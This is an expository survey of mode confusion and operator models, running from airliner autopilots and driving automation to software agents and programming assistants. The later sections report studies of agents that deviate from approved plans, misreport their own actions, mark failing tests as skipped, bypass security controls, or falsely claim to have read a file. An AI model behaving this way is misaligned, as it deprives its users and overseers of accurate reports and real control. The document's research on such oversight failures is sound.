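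Analysts have based operator models on manuals, expert ratings, a theory of memory, task descriptions, and both simulated and real drivers. To search for mode confusion, they need to know what operators believe, but a manual describes what operators should know and a task description covers only what they do.

### Manuals and training

Training manuals, which Degani and colleagues used, are attractive because every pilot on the aircraft gets the same text and another analyst can repeat the work. But turning a manual into a state machine takes more than transcription, as the work psychologist Denis Javaux found when he tried to write down the mode changes of a Boeing 737 autopilot. In *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results* (1998), he reports that the facts about each mode were scattered over several sections of the airline's operations manual. For example, the conditions under which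 the autopilot leaves vertical speed mode by itself were in passages on speed protection, not in any of the three passages on vertical speed mode.

Javaux also found the manual "sometimes incomplete, incoherent or erroneous". It left out a display reading that instructors knew about. If the aircraft levels off at an intermediate altitude during vertical navigation, the display shows the abbreviation for altitude hold, although vertical navigation is still engaged. Javaux needed a maintenance manual, interviews with instructors and an engineer, and simulator sessions to complete his description, which contained 44 rules for four modes.

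Those corrections belong in the machine model. An analyst who also adds them to the operator model, perhaps without noticing, will hide the gaps between the manual and the machine that Degani and Heymann's check is meant to find.

Pilots may also know much less than the manual contains. According to a 2014 Flight Safety Foundation guide quoted in Air Facts' *On automation and airmanship* (2020), many pilots poorly understand autopilot modes, partly because training stresses "button pushing" over accurate mental models. Sarter and Woods's simulator results also suggest such gaps in knowledge.

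### Expert ratings

Another approach is to ask people who know the machine. In the wheelchair study, one driver wrote down his own beliefs. In a larger study for Airbus, described by Crow and colleagues, Javaux gave seven of the company's instructors and test pilots a questionnaire on the 268 possible mode transitions of the A340 autopilot. They rated how important it was for safety that the pilot know each condition of each transition, from 1 (not at all important) to 4 (very important). Conditions averaging at least 2.5 went into a "minimal safe mental model", the simplest model with which a pilot could fly safely.

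For example, the real rule for engaging both autopilots at once requires the pilot to press both buttons with an approach mode armed or engaged and the airspeed within limits. The aircraft's pitch must also be between 10 degrees down and 22 degrees up, and its bank below 40 degrees. The experts gave the pitch and bank conditions an average score of 1.5, so the model omits both. This seems sensible, since an airliner on approach rarely banks at 40 degrees.

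The experts agreed on some transitions and differed widely on others, and averaging their ratings can hide the disagreement. If four of the seven rate a condition 4 and three rate it 1, the average is 2.7 and the condition is kept. If one of the four changes to 1, the average falls to 2.3 and the condition is dropped. Crow and colleagues also report that the experts worked by recalling incidents and difficult cases, which is likely to miss unusual combinations. They cite the A320 descent that became a climb as a case the method missed.

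The ratings concern what pilots need to know, so they are not evidence of what pilots actually know. Crow and colleagues proposed testing the ratings by building them into the pilot's side of a Murphi model and then raising or lowering the threshold. If a modelled pilot who knows only the highly rated conditions is surprised, the experts have left out something that matters. The paper does not carry out this test.

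### How a rule loses a condition

Javaux's earlier paper proposes a theory of which facts pilots are likely to lose. He had first tried to measure each rule's complexity by counting the checks needed to apply it. Under one rule, the autopilot switches to vertical speed mode if it is in altitude capture mode, the pilot selects a new altitude, and the change exceeds 100 feet. A pilot can stop checking as soon as one condition fails, so if each is equally likely to be true or false, the average number of checks is 1 + ½ + ¼ = 1.75. The measure identified some rules that pilots were known to find difficult, but it could not predict what they would get wrong.

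The theory that replaced it depends on how often pilots meet each rule and each condition. A rule that rarely applies leaves only a weak memory. A condition that is almost always true when its rule applies tends to disappear, because the pilot can ignore it and nearly always be right. The button for altitude hold is the simplest case. The full rule is:

> Altitude hold engages if the pilot presses the button **and** the autopilot is not following the glideslope, the radio beam that marks the descent path.

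Pilots press this button on most flights, almost always away from the beam. The rule that stays in memory is therefore:

> Altitude hold engages if the pilot presses the button.

A pilot who relies on the shorter rule and needs to level off during an approach will press the button repeatedly without success. Javaux gives two more examples from the same autopilot.

| Situation | What the autopilot does | What some pilots remember |
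|---|---|---|
| The aircraft nears the selected altitude after an abandoned landing | It levels off only if that altitude was more than 1,000 feet above the aircraft when the go-around began, and the tail's trim setting suits a single autopilot | It always levels off |
| The aircraft cannot keep its speed at the chosen rate of climb | Once the speed is 5 knots too low and not recovering, it changes to a mode with no fixed rate of climb | Nothing, because the whole rule is too rare |

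People look for patterns that let them remember one rule instead of several, and this also strengthens the false belief about go-arounds. After takeoff, and in two common climb modes, this autopilot levels off whenever it nears the selected altitude. A pilot who has learned that pattern will naturally extend it to a go-around, where the aircraft sometimes keeps climbing instead.

An analyst can use the theory to derive an operator model from the machine model by deleting conditions that are nearly always true and rules that almost never apply. The analyst then runs the simplified model against the full machine model. Crow and colleagues did this for a single transition when they omitted the rare switch to open climb from their model of an A320 pilot's beliefs.

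The evidence for the theory is promising but limited. Javaux got his frequencies by interviewing instructors, some of whom rarely flew ordinary airline flights. He reports that the theory, along with the effects of planning and cockpit layout, explained most or all of the known difficulties. But he had designed it to explain results like Sarter and Woods's, so fitting those results doesn't test it independently. Instructors also confirmed several difficulties that he had predicted before anyone reported them, which is stronger evidence. However, he doesn't say how many predictions they rejected, and he called the results preliminary.

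The predictions also depend on how the analyst divides the behaviour into rules. In Rushby's version of the kill-the-capture logic, the rule that disarms the capture applies at the end of almost every climb, so pilots have no reason to forget it from lack of use. But they rarely turn the wheel in the few seconds that follow. An analyst who wrote a separate rule for that case would predict the captain's mistake, which Rushby's six rules would not predict.

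### Task models with generated errors

Some analysts model what the operator does rather than what the operator believes. A task model breaks a job into activities and then into single actions, and gives the order in which a trained person performs them. Askarpour (2020), in *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics*, notes that such models normally describe correct behaviour, so errors have to be added. Analysts often start with the psychologist Erik Hollnagel's list of simple error types, which includes leaving out an action, repeating it, replacing it with another, and doing it too early or too late.

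In the aborted takeoff in Sarter and Woods's study, for example, the correct task at low speed is to disconnect the autothrottle and then pull the thrust levers back. A program that can leave out any one action produces two faulty versions of this task without needing a theory of why a pilot would forget, and one of them is the procedure that most of the pilots described.

Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu automated this kind of search and applied it to a radiation therapy machine. A model checker found a potential problem caused by one of the generated errors, and the researchers proposed a design change that prevented it.

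The method needs only the normal procedure and a limit on the number of errors. The limit matters because the number of variants grows quickly with the number of errors allowed. A ten-step task, for example, has 10 versions with one step missing and 45 with two. Searching the variants shows which slips the design tolerates but not which slips people make, and most designs will fail if the operator is allowed enough slips. Askarpour describes methods that attach probabilities to error types, but the figures depend heavily on the domain and on the amount and quality of the data.

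A generated error also differs from mode confusion. The captain who turned the wheel acted correctly for the mode he believed was active. A task model can include that action as an intrusion, but it has no variable for his belief, so it cannot be used to distinguish a confused pilot from a clumsy one. The remedies may differ, since a better mode display would help only the confused pilot.

### Learning a model from a simulated driver

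A cognitive architecture is a program meant to reproduce how people perceive, remember and decide. ACT-R, one of the best known, works in cycles of about 50 milliseconds. In each cycle it takes in information, selects a rule and carries out a mental or physical step. Psychologists have compared such programs with human performance on many tasks, which gives them a better empirical basis than an analyst's guess. But Askarpour points out that ACT-R has no formal definition that a model checker can read and is too detailed to search without heavy simplification. Earlier translations into formal models were specific to particular cases.

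Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, tried to learn the simplified version automatically. They started with an existing ACT-R model of a driver and modified it to follow another car on a single-lane road. The modeled driver watches the time headway (the gap to the car ahead divided by the driver's speed) and chooses an acceleration. They sorted headways into four levels and used the L\* algorithm, which Combéfis had used to learn operator models from a machine.

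Here, L\* queried the simulated driver with sequences of headway levels and recorded which internal rules fired and what acceleration the driver chose. The driver's response depended on earlier headway levels as well as the current one. At level 1, for example, it chose an acceleration of 0, 2 or −3 after three different histories. The learned model therefore needs states to keep track of what came before. It has 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each headway level in each state.

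Unlike the machines in Combéfis's work, ACT-R has no finite model that a model checker could compare with each candidate, so Hajnorouzi and colleagues tested each candidate with random input sequences. When its responses differed from ACT-R's, they gave the sequence to L\* as a counterexample. The 13-state model would lack any rare response that the random tests never triggered. The learner also assumed that the driver always responds the same way to the same inputs, although ACT-R can include random variation and people's responses certainly vary.

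The researchers then treated driving as a game between the automation and everything it does not control, including the driver, the car ahead and sensor errors. The program UPPAAL searched for a strategy that would keep the car from passing the one in front, whatever the others did within the model. It found one with three modes. In the nominal mode, the driver's acceleration goes through unchanged. When the headway or the time to collision gets too short, the automation warns the driver, and if the danger is serious, it overrides the driver and brakes.

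Sample traces mostly match this description. In two rows marked as nominal, the applied acceleration differs from the driver's choice, possibly because the columns record different moments.

The proposal includes a second round of counterexamples. The analyst runs the finished strategy with the full ACT-R driver, and if the car gets into danger, the learner uses that run to improve the driver model, from which a new strategy is produced. The paper's conclusion presents this loop as a key contribution, but the study did not apply it, and nobody has proved that it would end. The guarantee therefore covers only the 13-state driver model. Whether it extends to the ACT-R driver or to a person is still to be tested.

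The operator models in earlier sections represent the operator's understanding of the automation. The learned model is the automation's model of the driver, and it has no variable for the driver's understanding of the automation. Suppose the driver presses the accelerator and the car brakes. This is a success in the game because the cars stay apart, but it is an automation surprise for the driver, who may not know that an override mode exists.

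### Fitting a model to each driver

In *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2025) had sixteen participants aged 19 to 31 drive a simulated car that could steer and control its speed by itself. The route passed through construction zones, and participants could switch the automation on or off at any time. The simulation paused at intersections, where they rated their trust in the automation, the risk of an accident and their mental workload from 0 to 100.

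The model updates each of the three ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, once a second. For trust:

> trust(*k* + 1) = *a* × trust(*k*) + *b* × *d*(*k*) + *c*

Here *d* is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. The driver uses the automation if trust is above its threshold, perceived risk is below its threshold, or workload is above its threshold. The model has three coefficients for each of the three ratings, plus the three thresholds. The researchers estimated all 12 parameters separately for each driver.

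As an example with invented values, let *a* = 0.98, *b* = −0.01 and *c* = 0.014, with a trust threshold of 0.5, and suppose that neither risk nor workload would keep the automation on. On an ordinary road, trust settles at 0.014 / 0.02 = 0.7. In a construction zone, it falls towards 0.2 and drops below the threshold after 26 seconds, when the driver takes over. Jeevanandam and Jain interpret the positive average values of *c* as a steady rise in the ratings over time, but trust can also be stable with a positive *c* when *a* is below 1, as in this example.

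They counted a fit as good if the typical error was at most 0.1 for each of the three ratings and the model matched the driver's use of the automation more than 80% of the time. Seven of the 16 drivers met both conditions. For these seven, the researchers refitted the model to the first half of the data and tested it on the second half.

| Driver | Correct about use, fitted to all the data | Correct about use in the unseen half |
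|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 41% |
| 2 | 90% | 82% |
| 3 | 84% | 82% |
| 6 | 89% | 100% |
| 9 | 87% | 67% |
| 12 | 84% | 36% |
| 15 | 89% | 88% |

Four of the seven stayed above 80%, and only driver 6 also met the standard for all three ratings. For driver 3, the model predicted all three of the driver's takeovers in the second half. The figures for driver 2 need more caution because, in the fit to all the data, none of the predicted ratings ever crossed a threshold. The model therefore made the same prediction throughout, and it was still right 90% of the time because the driver seldom changed behavior.

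The model is small enough to fit from a few minutes of one person's driving, which is its main advantage over the probabilistic models it is meant to replace. It records whether the automation is on but, like the learned driver, has no variable for whether the driver thinks it is on. It therefore cannot represent mode confusion, such as when a driver thinks the automation is on but it is off. The automation in the experiment also never made a mistake, so the data cannot show how drivers react to one.

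### Whose beliefs the analysis should use

These difficulties support a general objection to comparing automation with operators' beliefs. Beliefs differ between people, change with experience, and can't be observed directly. The Airbus experts disagreed about what a pilot needs to know, and a single model structure fitted fewer than half of 16 drivers. If Javaux is right, a pilot's understanding also shifts after training towards whatever that pilot meets most often, so a model that was accurate at the end of the course will gradually become inaccurate, even without the momentary lapses of Rushby's forgetful operator.

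The best way to avoid guessing at the operator model is to take it from the official manual, as Degani and Heymann do. If the aircraft contradicts the manual, something is wrong whoever is flying, and the analyst can report it without studying pilots' psychology. Pilots who believe the manual will be surprised, and any who know better have learned it in spite of their training.

Javaux's experience with the 737 manual weakens the reply less than it seems to. An erroneous manual makes mismatches more likely, but each one is still a defect, although the repair may be to correct a sentence in the manual rather than change the autopilot. A mismatch can be harmless if it concerns something no crew would ever do, which the analyst has to judge case by case.

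The reply works only for finding faults, because one bad case is enough to establish a fault. To certify that a design will not confuse its operators, an analyst would have to show that the design passes the check for every set of beliefs operators actually hold. The manual's model is only one such set, and the simulator studies suggest that few pilots hold it.

An analyst could try to cover the rest by having the model checker check every combination of conditions the pilot might have forgotten. Twenty such conditions give 2²⁰ possible operator models, a little over a million, and a single search can include them all. Almost any useful autopilot would fail, since a forgotten condition will matter somewhere. The failures would still show which conditions a pilot must not forget, which is the list the Airbus experts were trying to write from memory.

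The airline would then have to find out whether its pilots know what is on the list, and testing can only partly establish this. If 20 randomly chosen pilots all know a condition, the share of pilots who don't could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The test would also show only what those pilots knew that day, when asked directly.

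## How people misjudge driving automation and software agents

The owner of a car that steers itself on the motorway is a supervisor, someone who monitors automation and intervenes when needed without controlling it continuously. So is a programmer who hands a task to a software agent, a program that uses a language model to plan its own steps and carries them out with tools such as a file editor. Both supervise learned automation, whose behaviour comes at least partly from training on data instead of hand-written rules. An airline can question its pilots about the autopilot, but nobody questions these supervisors about the automation they use.

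With learned automation, a surprise may not mean that the user misunderstood the system. The kill-the-capture autopilot apparently followed its design, which differed from what the pilot believed. But a driver may understand a car well and still be surprised when it fails to detect a pedestrian, as may a user whose agent deletes a file it was told to keep. User studies often count both kinds of surprise together.

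### A test for separating surprise from malfunction

To sort these events, compare what the system did with what its documentation says and what the user expected.

| What happened | Label |
|---|---|
| The system did what its documentation says, and the user expected something else | Automation surprise |
| The system broke an instruction or contradicted its documentation | Fault in the system |
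| The documentation promises nothing definite about this behaviour, and the system broke no instruction | Neither |

An instruction counts only if the documentation says or clearly implies that the system can carry it out. Otherwise, a text-only assistant would be at fault whenever somebody told it to draw a picture.

The documentation also has to be definite. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes that providers of chat assistants warn users that the system can make mistakes and advise them to check important information. Such a warning is compatible with anything the assistant might do, just as every machine refines CHAOS. If it counted as documentation, a provider could classify any malfunction as the user's misunderstanding.

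### Drivers and silent failures

Most cars with driving automation on sale today are at Level 2 of the scale published by SAE, an engineering standards body. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road continuously and remains responsible. In *DEV*, Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025) write that drivers overtrust such systems, are unaware of the systems' limits and suffer mode confusion, and that the SAE levels do little to help drivers understand their responsibilities. The paper proposes a framework for adjusting the automation and contains no measurements, so it cannot show how common these problems are.

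Two recent simulator experiments studied silent failures, in which the car does not detect a hazard, gives no warning and keeps driving. In Wang, He and colleagues' *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), 48 drivers aged 23 to 42, all familiar with driving automation, each drove a loop with six such failures. In one failure, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked car. Half the drivers drove by day and half by night.

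The researchers projected information about the automation onto the driver's view of the road. One group saw coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, another saw the car's planned path, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. During a failure, the hazard had no box or the planned path ran through it, so an attentive driver could spot the error before the car acted on it.

Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 events in the paper's summary of outcomes, with an average of about 1.1 seconds to spare. Six failures for each of 48 drivers would make 288 events, so the summary leaves out about a quarter of them. The odds of taking over were roughly 15 times lower at night, although the data are compatible with anything from 6 to 40 times lower.

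The evidence that the displays helped is indirect. Drivers who saw the boxes rated their awareness of the situation 0.6 points higher than drivers with no display (the average rating was 5.2 out of 7). Drivers who rated their awareness higher were also more likely to take over. Wang and colleagues found no significant further effect of the display on takeovers after accounting for these ratings, and conclude that the displays work by improving awareness.

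But drivers gave these ratings after each event, when they knew whether they had caught the failure. Someone who has just braked in time will probably remember having been alert. The paper acknowledges that knowing the outcome can influence such answers. Its discussion also describes a "night-time vigilance effect" with higher awareness in darkness, which contradicts its table, where awareness is slightly lower at night.

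Showing the planned path raised trust by about 16 points compared with no display, and showing both the path and the boxes raised it by about 21 (ratings ran from 0 to 91). Yet the combined display produced lower awareness than the boxes alone. Drivers can therefore trust a car more because it displays its plans, even when some of those plans lead into a hazard.

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) studied how drivers and automation share the steering. Their 24 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road. On each of eight automated drives, the car steered towards a motorcyclist it had not detected.

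On four drives, the driver and the automation could turn the wheel at the same time. On the other four, the driver gained sole control by applying more than a small torque. Once the torque had stayed below that threshold for more than a second, the automation gradually took control back. This is an indirect mode transition, and no sound announced it. After each drive, drivers answered questions about control, trust and responsibility, but they were not asked whether they had known who was steering at a given moment. The experiment therefore did not measure mode confusion, although it offered a promising setting for studying it.

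George and colleagues found that drivers felt less understood by the car when their steering conflicted more with the automation's. Some also said that resistance from the wheel reduced their sense of control. Because the study had 24 participants, all from one university, the researchers treat the results as preliminary evidence for their method of measuring control.

Both experiments probably make drivers look better prepared than they are on the road. Wang and colleagues' participants practised a silent failure beforehand. George and colleagues warned theirs that the automation "may falsely detect objects" and that they would need to intervene when it behaved unsafely. By the test above, that warning is too vague to make a missed motorcyclist an automation surprise, because it does not say which objects the car will miss. The miss does not count as a fault either, because the simulated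 car had no manual promising that it would detect motorcyclists.

Real crashes are at least as hard to classify. Wang and colleagues cite a 2016 Tesla crash in Florida and a 2018 Uber crash in Tempe as examples of failures in perception that became serious when drivers were unaware of the danger. An unaware driver may have believed that the car had detected the hazard, been wrong about which functions were on, or been looking elsewhere. Only the second of these is mode confusion, so an investigator has to establish what the driver believed as well as what the car failed to do.

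### Requests that a programming assistant could not fulfil

The test is easier to apply to a system whose abilities are public. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves et al., 2025) analysed conversations from a free chat service that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. The published source code shows that the service only passed text to and from the model. It could not open web pages, run programs, produce images or remember earlier conversations.

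One study used language models to screen 11,429 conversations containing Python code, then checked 754 candidates by hand. Of these, 450 contained a request that seemed to assume an ability the assistant lacked.

| What the user seemed to assume | Conversations |
|---|---|
| The assistant can read a web page or other online source | 221 |
| It works as a calculator or equation solver | 85 |
| It can run code | 84 |
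| It can produce images, sound or video | 62 |
| It remembers earlier conversations | 8 |
| It can act on the user's own computer | 7 |
| It knows about software newer than its training data | 6 |
| It obeys a command to clear the conversation | 5 |

One user asked for a picture of a Gaussian function, or bell curve, and received Python code to plot it. The user objected that the assistant should draw the plot in the chat window. This is an automation surprise, because the service did all that its published configuration allowed and the user expected more. The source code shows what the service could do, but few users will have read it.

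In another conversation, the assistant said it had reviewed a particular file on the code-sharing site GitHub, which was impossible. If the user had expected it to read the file, the user was mistaken. But the reply was a fault, because it contradicted the published configuration. One exchange can therefore contain both a surprise and a fault, and here the fault hides the surprise by confirming what the user already believed.

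An explicit correction appeared in about 25% of the conversations about online sources and 36% of those about running code. These figures are approximate because they come from searches for phrases such as "I cannot". Cockpit displays can be easy to overlook, but the kill-the-capture display was accurate. By contrast, a user who relied on this assistant's account of itself would often have been worse informed than one who ignored it.

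The feedback seems to have affected whether people repeated the mistake. O'Brien and colleagues used internet addresses as a rough substitute for individual users. Of the 144 addresses that sent requests assuming web access, 26 did so in more than one conversation. The 62 requests for images and other non-text output came from 62 different addresses. Users can easily see that no picture has arrived, but they can mistake an invented summary of a web page for a real one. The researchers note that disappointed users may instead have stopped using the service.

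The five attempts to clear the conversation come closest to mode confusion. One user finished a debugging task and typed "clear". The assistant answered "Understood!" and invited further questions, but the service had no such command and kept sending the earlier messages to the model. If the user thought the conversation had been cleared, they were wrong about a state that could affect every later answer. The user then moved on to a new topic, which they might have done whether or not they noticed that nothing had been cleared.

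This uncertainty affects the whole study. A person may ask for something impossible just to see what happens, so O'Brien and colleagues call these cases potential misconceptions. The particular assumptions have also become outdated. In 2023, OpenAI introduced a tool for running Python as an option for paying GPT-4 users, and it later made the tool a default feature. A request to run code could therefore be a mistake in one product and reasonable in another with a similar text box.

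### Complaints about delegated work

Agents act on users' requests instead of only answering them, so they can depart from expectations in more ways. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) gathered 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities, three about coding and five about AI agents more broadly. A language model identified 6,623 descriptions of failures in 4,367 of the posts and sorted them into 23 categories. In a check against human labels on 95 posts, its labels were nearly always right, but it missed about a third of the failures.

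Mittal and colleagues define a delegation failure as behaviour that departs from how the user expects the agent to carry out the task, excluding cases in which the agent was not capable enough. This definition covers all three outcomes of the test, so the total cannot be used as a count of automation surprises.

One user reported that an agent "quietly does something else" after the user approves its plan. An approved plan is an instruction, and submitting a plan for approval implies that the agent will follow it. If this account is accurate, the user's expectation was correct and the fault is in the agent, not the user's mental model.

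Another user watched an agent process 50 items one by one, calling a language model for each, when a simple lookup would have worked. The account includes no instruction about method. Unless the product's documentation promises economical methods, the agent broke no instruction and contradicted no promise, so neither label fits. The user's complaint is still reasonable. A provider could state how much the agent will spend before checking with the user, which would make similar cases easy to classify.

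Three large categories look mostly like faults: ignoring explicit instructions (13.0% of the reported failures), departing from the expected or agreed course (11.5%) and misreporting what the agent had done (10.3%). The largest category, at 15.4%, is continuing to run without making progress. Labeling cases in this last category would require knowing what each vendor promised about when its product would stop, which users seldom have reason to mention in a complaint.

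Over the 18 months, failures to follow instructions and plans fell from 31% to 21% of monthly reports, while complaints about wasted resources and stopping at the wrong time became more common. Mittal and colleagues suggest that agents became better at following instructions and users gave them larger jobs. If so, complaints are shifting from a kind the test can usually label to a kind that depends on promises that may never have been made.

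These are shares of complaints, so they do not show how often each failure happens. To estimate that, the researchers surveyed 73 experienced users in July and August 2026. Each user rated five categories, illustrated with short scenarios based on the Reddit posts, so each category received ratings from 14 to 17 people. Fifteen of 17 had seen an agent defer to the user despite contrary evidence, but only one of 14 had seen an agent expose private information. The survey ranking was unrelated to the Reddit ranking.

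Participants' memories were also unreliable. Before seeing any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific delegation failure. None of these accounts mentioned over-positive responses, such as flattery, but 13 of the 16 people later asked about such responses said they had experienced them.

Participants expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. Many of these ratings came from people who had never knowingly encountered the failure, so the ratings partly reflect what people imagined. If they were right, the survey would undercount serious failures. Five of 17 participants had seen an agent bypass a security control, but this may also have happened to some of the other 12 without their noticing. Surveys of pilots also miss mode confusions that nobody detected.

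### What developers check

Whether a user notices such a failure depends on what they look at. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All of them used software agents, 12 of them every day. Twelve of the 17 worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers.

The developers supervised agents at four stages. They set limits in advance (for example, by listing files the agent must never delete), agreed on a plan with the agent, watched it work, and reviewed the result. Watching was rare, and most never deliberately looked at the agent's reasoning while it ran. One said, "I don't care what it does in between". Some intervened when a run took unusually long. One developer found that correcting an agent partway through did not work, so they had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

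Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the developers rarely watched their agents work because they gave them small, quick tasks. This is sensible, since less can go wrong in a short task before the review. Because the tasks were short, the findings may not apply to agents that run for hours.

The developers talked most about reviewing and relied on four shortcuts to speed it up. Mittal and colleagues' collection contains reports that contradict the assumption behind each shortcut.

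| Shortcut | Assumption | Contrary reports in Mittal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Check the plan instead of the work | The agent did what it planned | Agents departed from the expected or agreed course (11.5% of reported failures) |
| Rely on the tests | Code that passes is correct | An agent asked to make failing tests pass marked them to be skipped |
| Skim the summary and the changes | A serious problem will stand out | Agents misreported their own actions (10.3%) |
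| Trust the agent in unfamiliar areas | The agent knows more than the user | Agents expressed unjustified confidence (3.6%) |

The reports show that each shortcut can fail, but not how often. A developer who checks only the plan will be right whenever the agent follows it, which may be nearly always. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can read everything an agent produces and still save time by using it. Some developers checked more carefully when the risk was higher. One read every line intended for a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

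The shortcuts resemble pilots' trust that an armed capture will end the climb. In both cases, people rely on a rule that usually works instead of checking continuously. The pilots' rule, however, failed in a particular sequence that an analyst could find and a training department could teach. The interviews don't include a comparable list of conditions under which an agent will depart from its plan.

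### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues are more pessimistic about these habits, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". The idea goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that automation leaves operators with less practice and less awareness of the situation, even though they must still take over when it fails.

According to the paper, software agents produce plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and ask for approval so often that users stop considering each request. People who hand their work to agents lose the skill needed to judge it, and beginners may never acquire that skill.

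In training, developers often use people's approval as a sign that a system has done well. If tired supervisors approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, further training could favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which would make careful supervision even harder. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and do not claim to have observed it.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while keeping track of its plan as it unfolds. They also point to users who report losing concentration, and they doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents are changing.

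The paper partly agrees with those who say that better tools and clearer explanations will solve the problem, and it recommends some such tools. But an explanation helps only if users read it critically, and according to the paper, critical reading is one of the abilities that decline. Explanations can also be wrong or increase unjustified trust. An interface alone cannot deal with long shifts or employers who reward only speed, so organisations would need to provide breaks, rotate staff and keep people practised at working without the agent.

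The remaining objection is that agents will become so well aligned with people's wishes that nobody needs to supervise them. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that laws and safety frameworks already require oversight. They think training on users' preferences would not be enough, because users often prefer agreeable and confident answers that make them less sceptical.

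The replies show that none of the objections is decisive, but they do not establish that supervisors of agents get worse over time. The paper presents no new data, and much of its evidence concerns other uses of AI. For example, it cites as initial evidence a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity. For experienced developers, it relies on Dhanorkar and colleagues, whose interviews took place at a single point in time and so could not reveal a decline. Passi co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent.

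Mittal and colleagues' survey offers slight evidence that people adapt. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than did those who only thought it plausible, and they more often proposed checking the work or changing the instructions. But people who notice failures easily are also more likely to know that they have experienced one. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. This would be a better measure, and an employer who repeated it with the same reviewers for a year could see whether they were getting better or worse at catching errors.

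### Where the comparison with cockpits weakens

Pilots take a long course on a particular aircraft and can still finish it with gaps in their knowledge. Drivers and users of software agents often get no training, and the chat service in O'Brien and colleagues' study did not require an account. Degani and Heymann could take their operator model from a training manual, but analysts of these systems often cannot. They can still compare a car with its handbook, but they cannot assume that the driver has read it.

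An autopilot's rules also stay fixed long enough for pilots to learn them and for investigators to collect incidents, but a software provider can change the model, the tools or the default settings between one session and the next. A user who correctly learned last year that an assistant could not run code may be wrong today. Usage studies go out of date for the same reason. The conversations in O'Brien and colleagues' study are more than two years old, and Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews are more than a year old.

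The main difference is in the modes themselves. Airbus experts could rate the conditions of 268 mode transitions because the manufacturer had a list of them. An agent's response to the next input may depend on the model version, the standing instructions, the permissions, the connected tools and everything said so far. One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study did not know which model his agent used, because a different team had set it up. Another noticed that after half an hour to an hour of work, an agent began doing things he had not asked for. The length of a conversation can thus work like a mode, although no display labels it as one and no manual gives the point at which behaviour changes.

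Driving automation still has recognisable functions that are on or off, but they could become harder to follow. Halin and colleagues propose that the car continuously adjust how much of the driving it does, according to the driver's condition and the surroundings. They expect gradual changes to help drivers update their mental models, but each adjustment would also be an indirect mode transition. The framework has not yet been tested with drivers.

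Some parts of an agent have definite modes, and the comparison with cockpits holds for those parts. One user in Mittal and colleagues' collection wanted only advice from an agent, but it began rewriting the document. If the product had an advice-only setting and the user wrongly believed it was on, this was ordinary mode confusion. If the setting was on and the agent edited the document anyway, the fault was in the agent. If the product had no such setting and the user never stated the limit, this was not mode confusion, because no advice-only mode existed.

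## Extending the formal analysis to learned automation

A lane-keeping system combines rules written by engineers with a trained neural network. The rules determine when the system is on, when it warns the driver and when it hands back control, while the network finds the lane in the camera image. An analyst can analyse the rules in much the same way as the MD-88 autopilot, but the network violates several assumptions of the earlier methods.

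### Which assumptions a learned component breaks

Degani and Heymann's method needs an explicit model of a deterministic machine, a fully specified task, and an operator model that stays the same long enough to be checked.

The weights of a trained network specify it completely, but they don't describe modes or the events that lead from one mode to another. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* with TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that guides aircraft along taxiways. TaxiNet has 24 layers and takes a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers, from which it estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. A complete machine model would also have to include the camera and everything that might appear in its images.

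TaxiNet gives the same output whenever it receives the same image, but the camera on an aircraft two metres from the centre line can capture many different images, depending on the light and weather. If the analyst describes the system only by the aircraft's position, the system can therefore respond in different ways from the same state, which makes it nondeterministic. Displaying the missing fact, which is the remedy for a deterministic machine, may not help here. If the fact is a patch of glare, for example, showing it to the pilot would not reveal how the network will respond. Software agents can be nondeterministic even for identical inputs, because many language models generate text partly at random.

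Part of the task specification still applies to learned automation. An analyst can still require the driver to know whether lane keeping is on. But the driver also needs to know whether the system has found the right lane, and the analyst cannot determine this from the machine's state alone because it also depends on the road. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) describes the lack of clear, usable requirements for such systems as a significant bottleneck for verification.

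The operator model becomes less stable because the machine itself changes. A manufacturer can retrain a network and send it to cars overnight, and some systems keep learning while people use them.

### Analysing the rules around the network

An analyst can leave the network out and check only the hand-written mode logic. The analyst then models the network's outputs as events that may occur at any time, as Rushby did with the aircraft nearing its target altitude. If the search finds no error states, that result holds whatever the network does, at least for the modes in the model.

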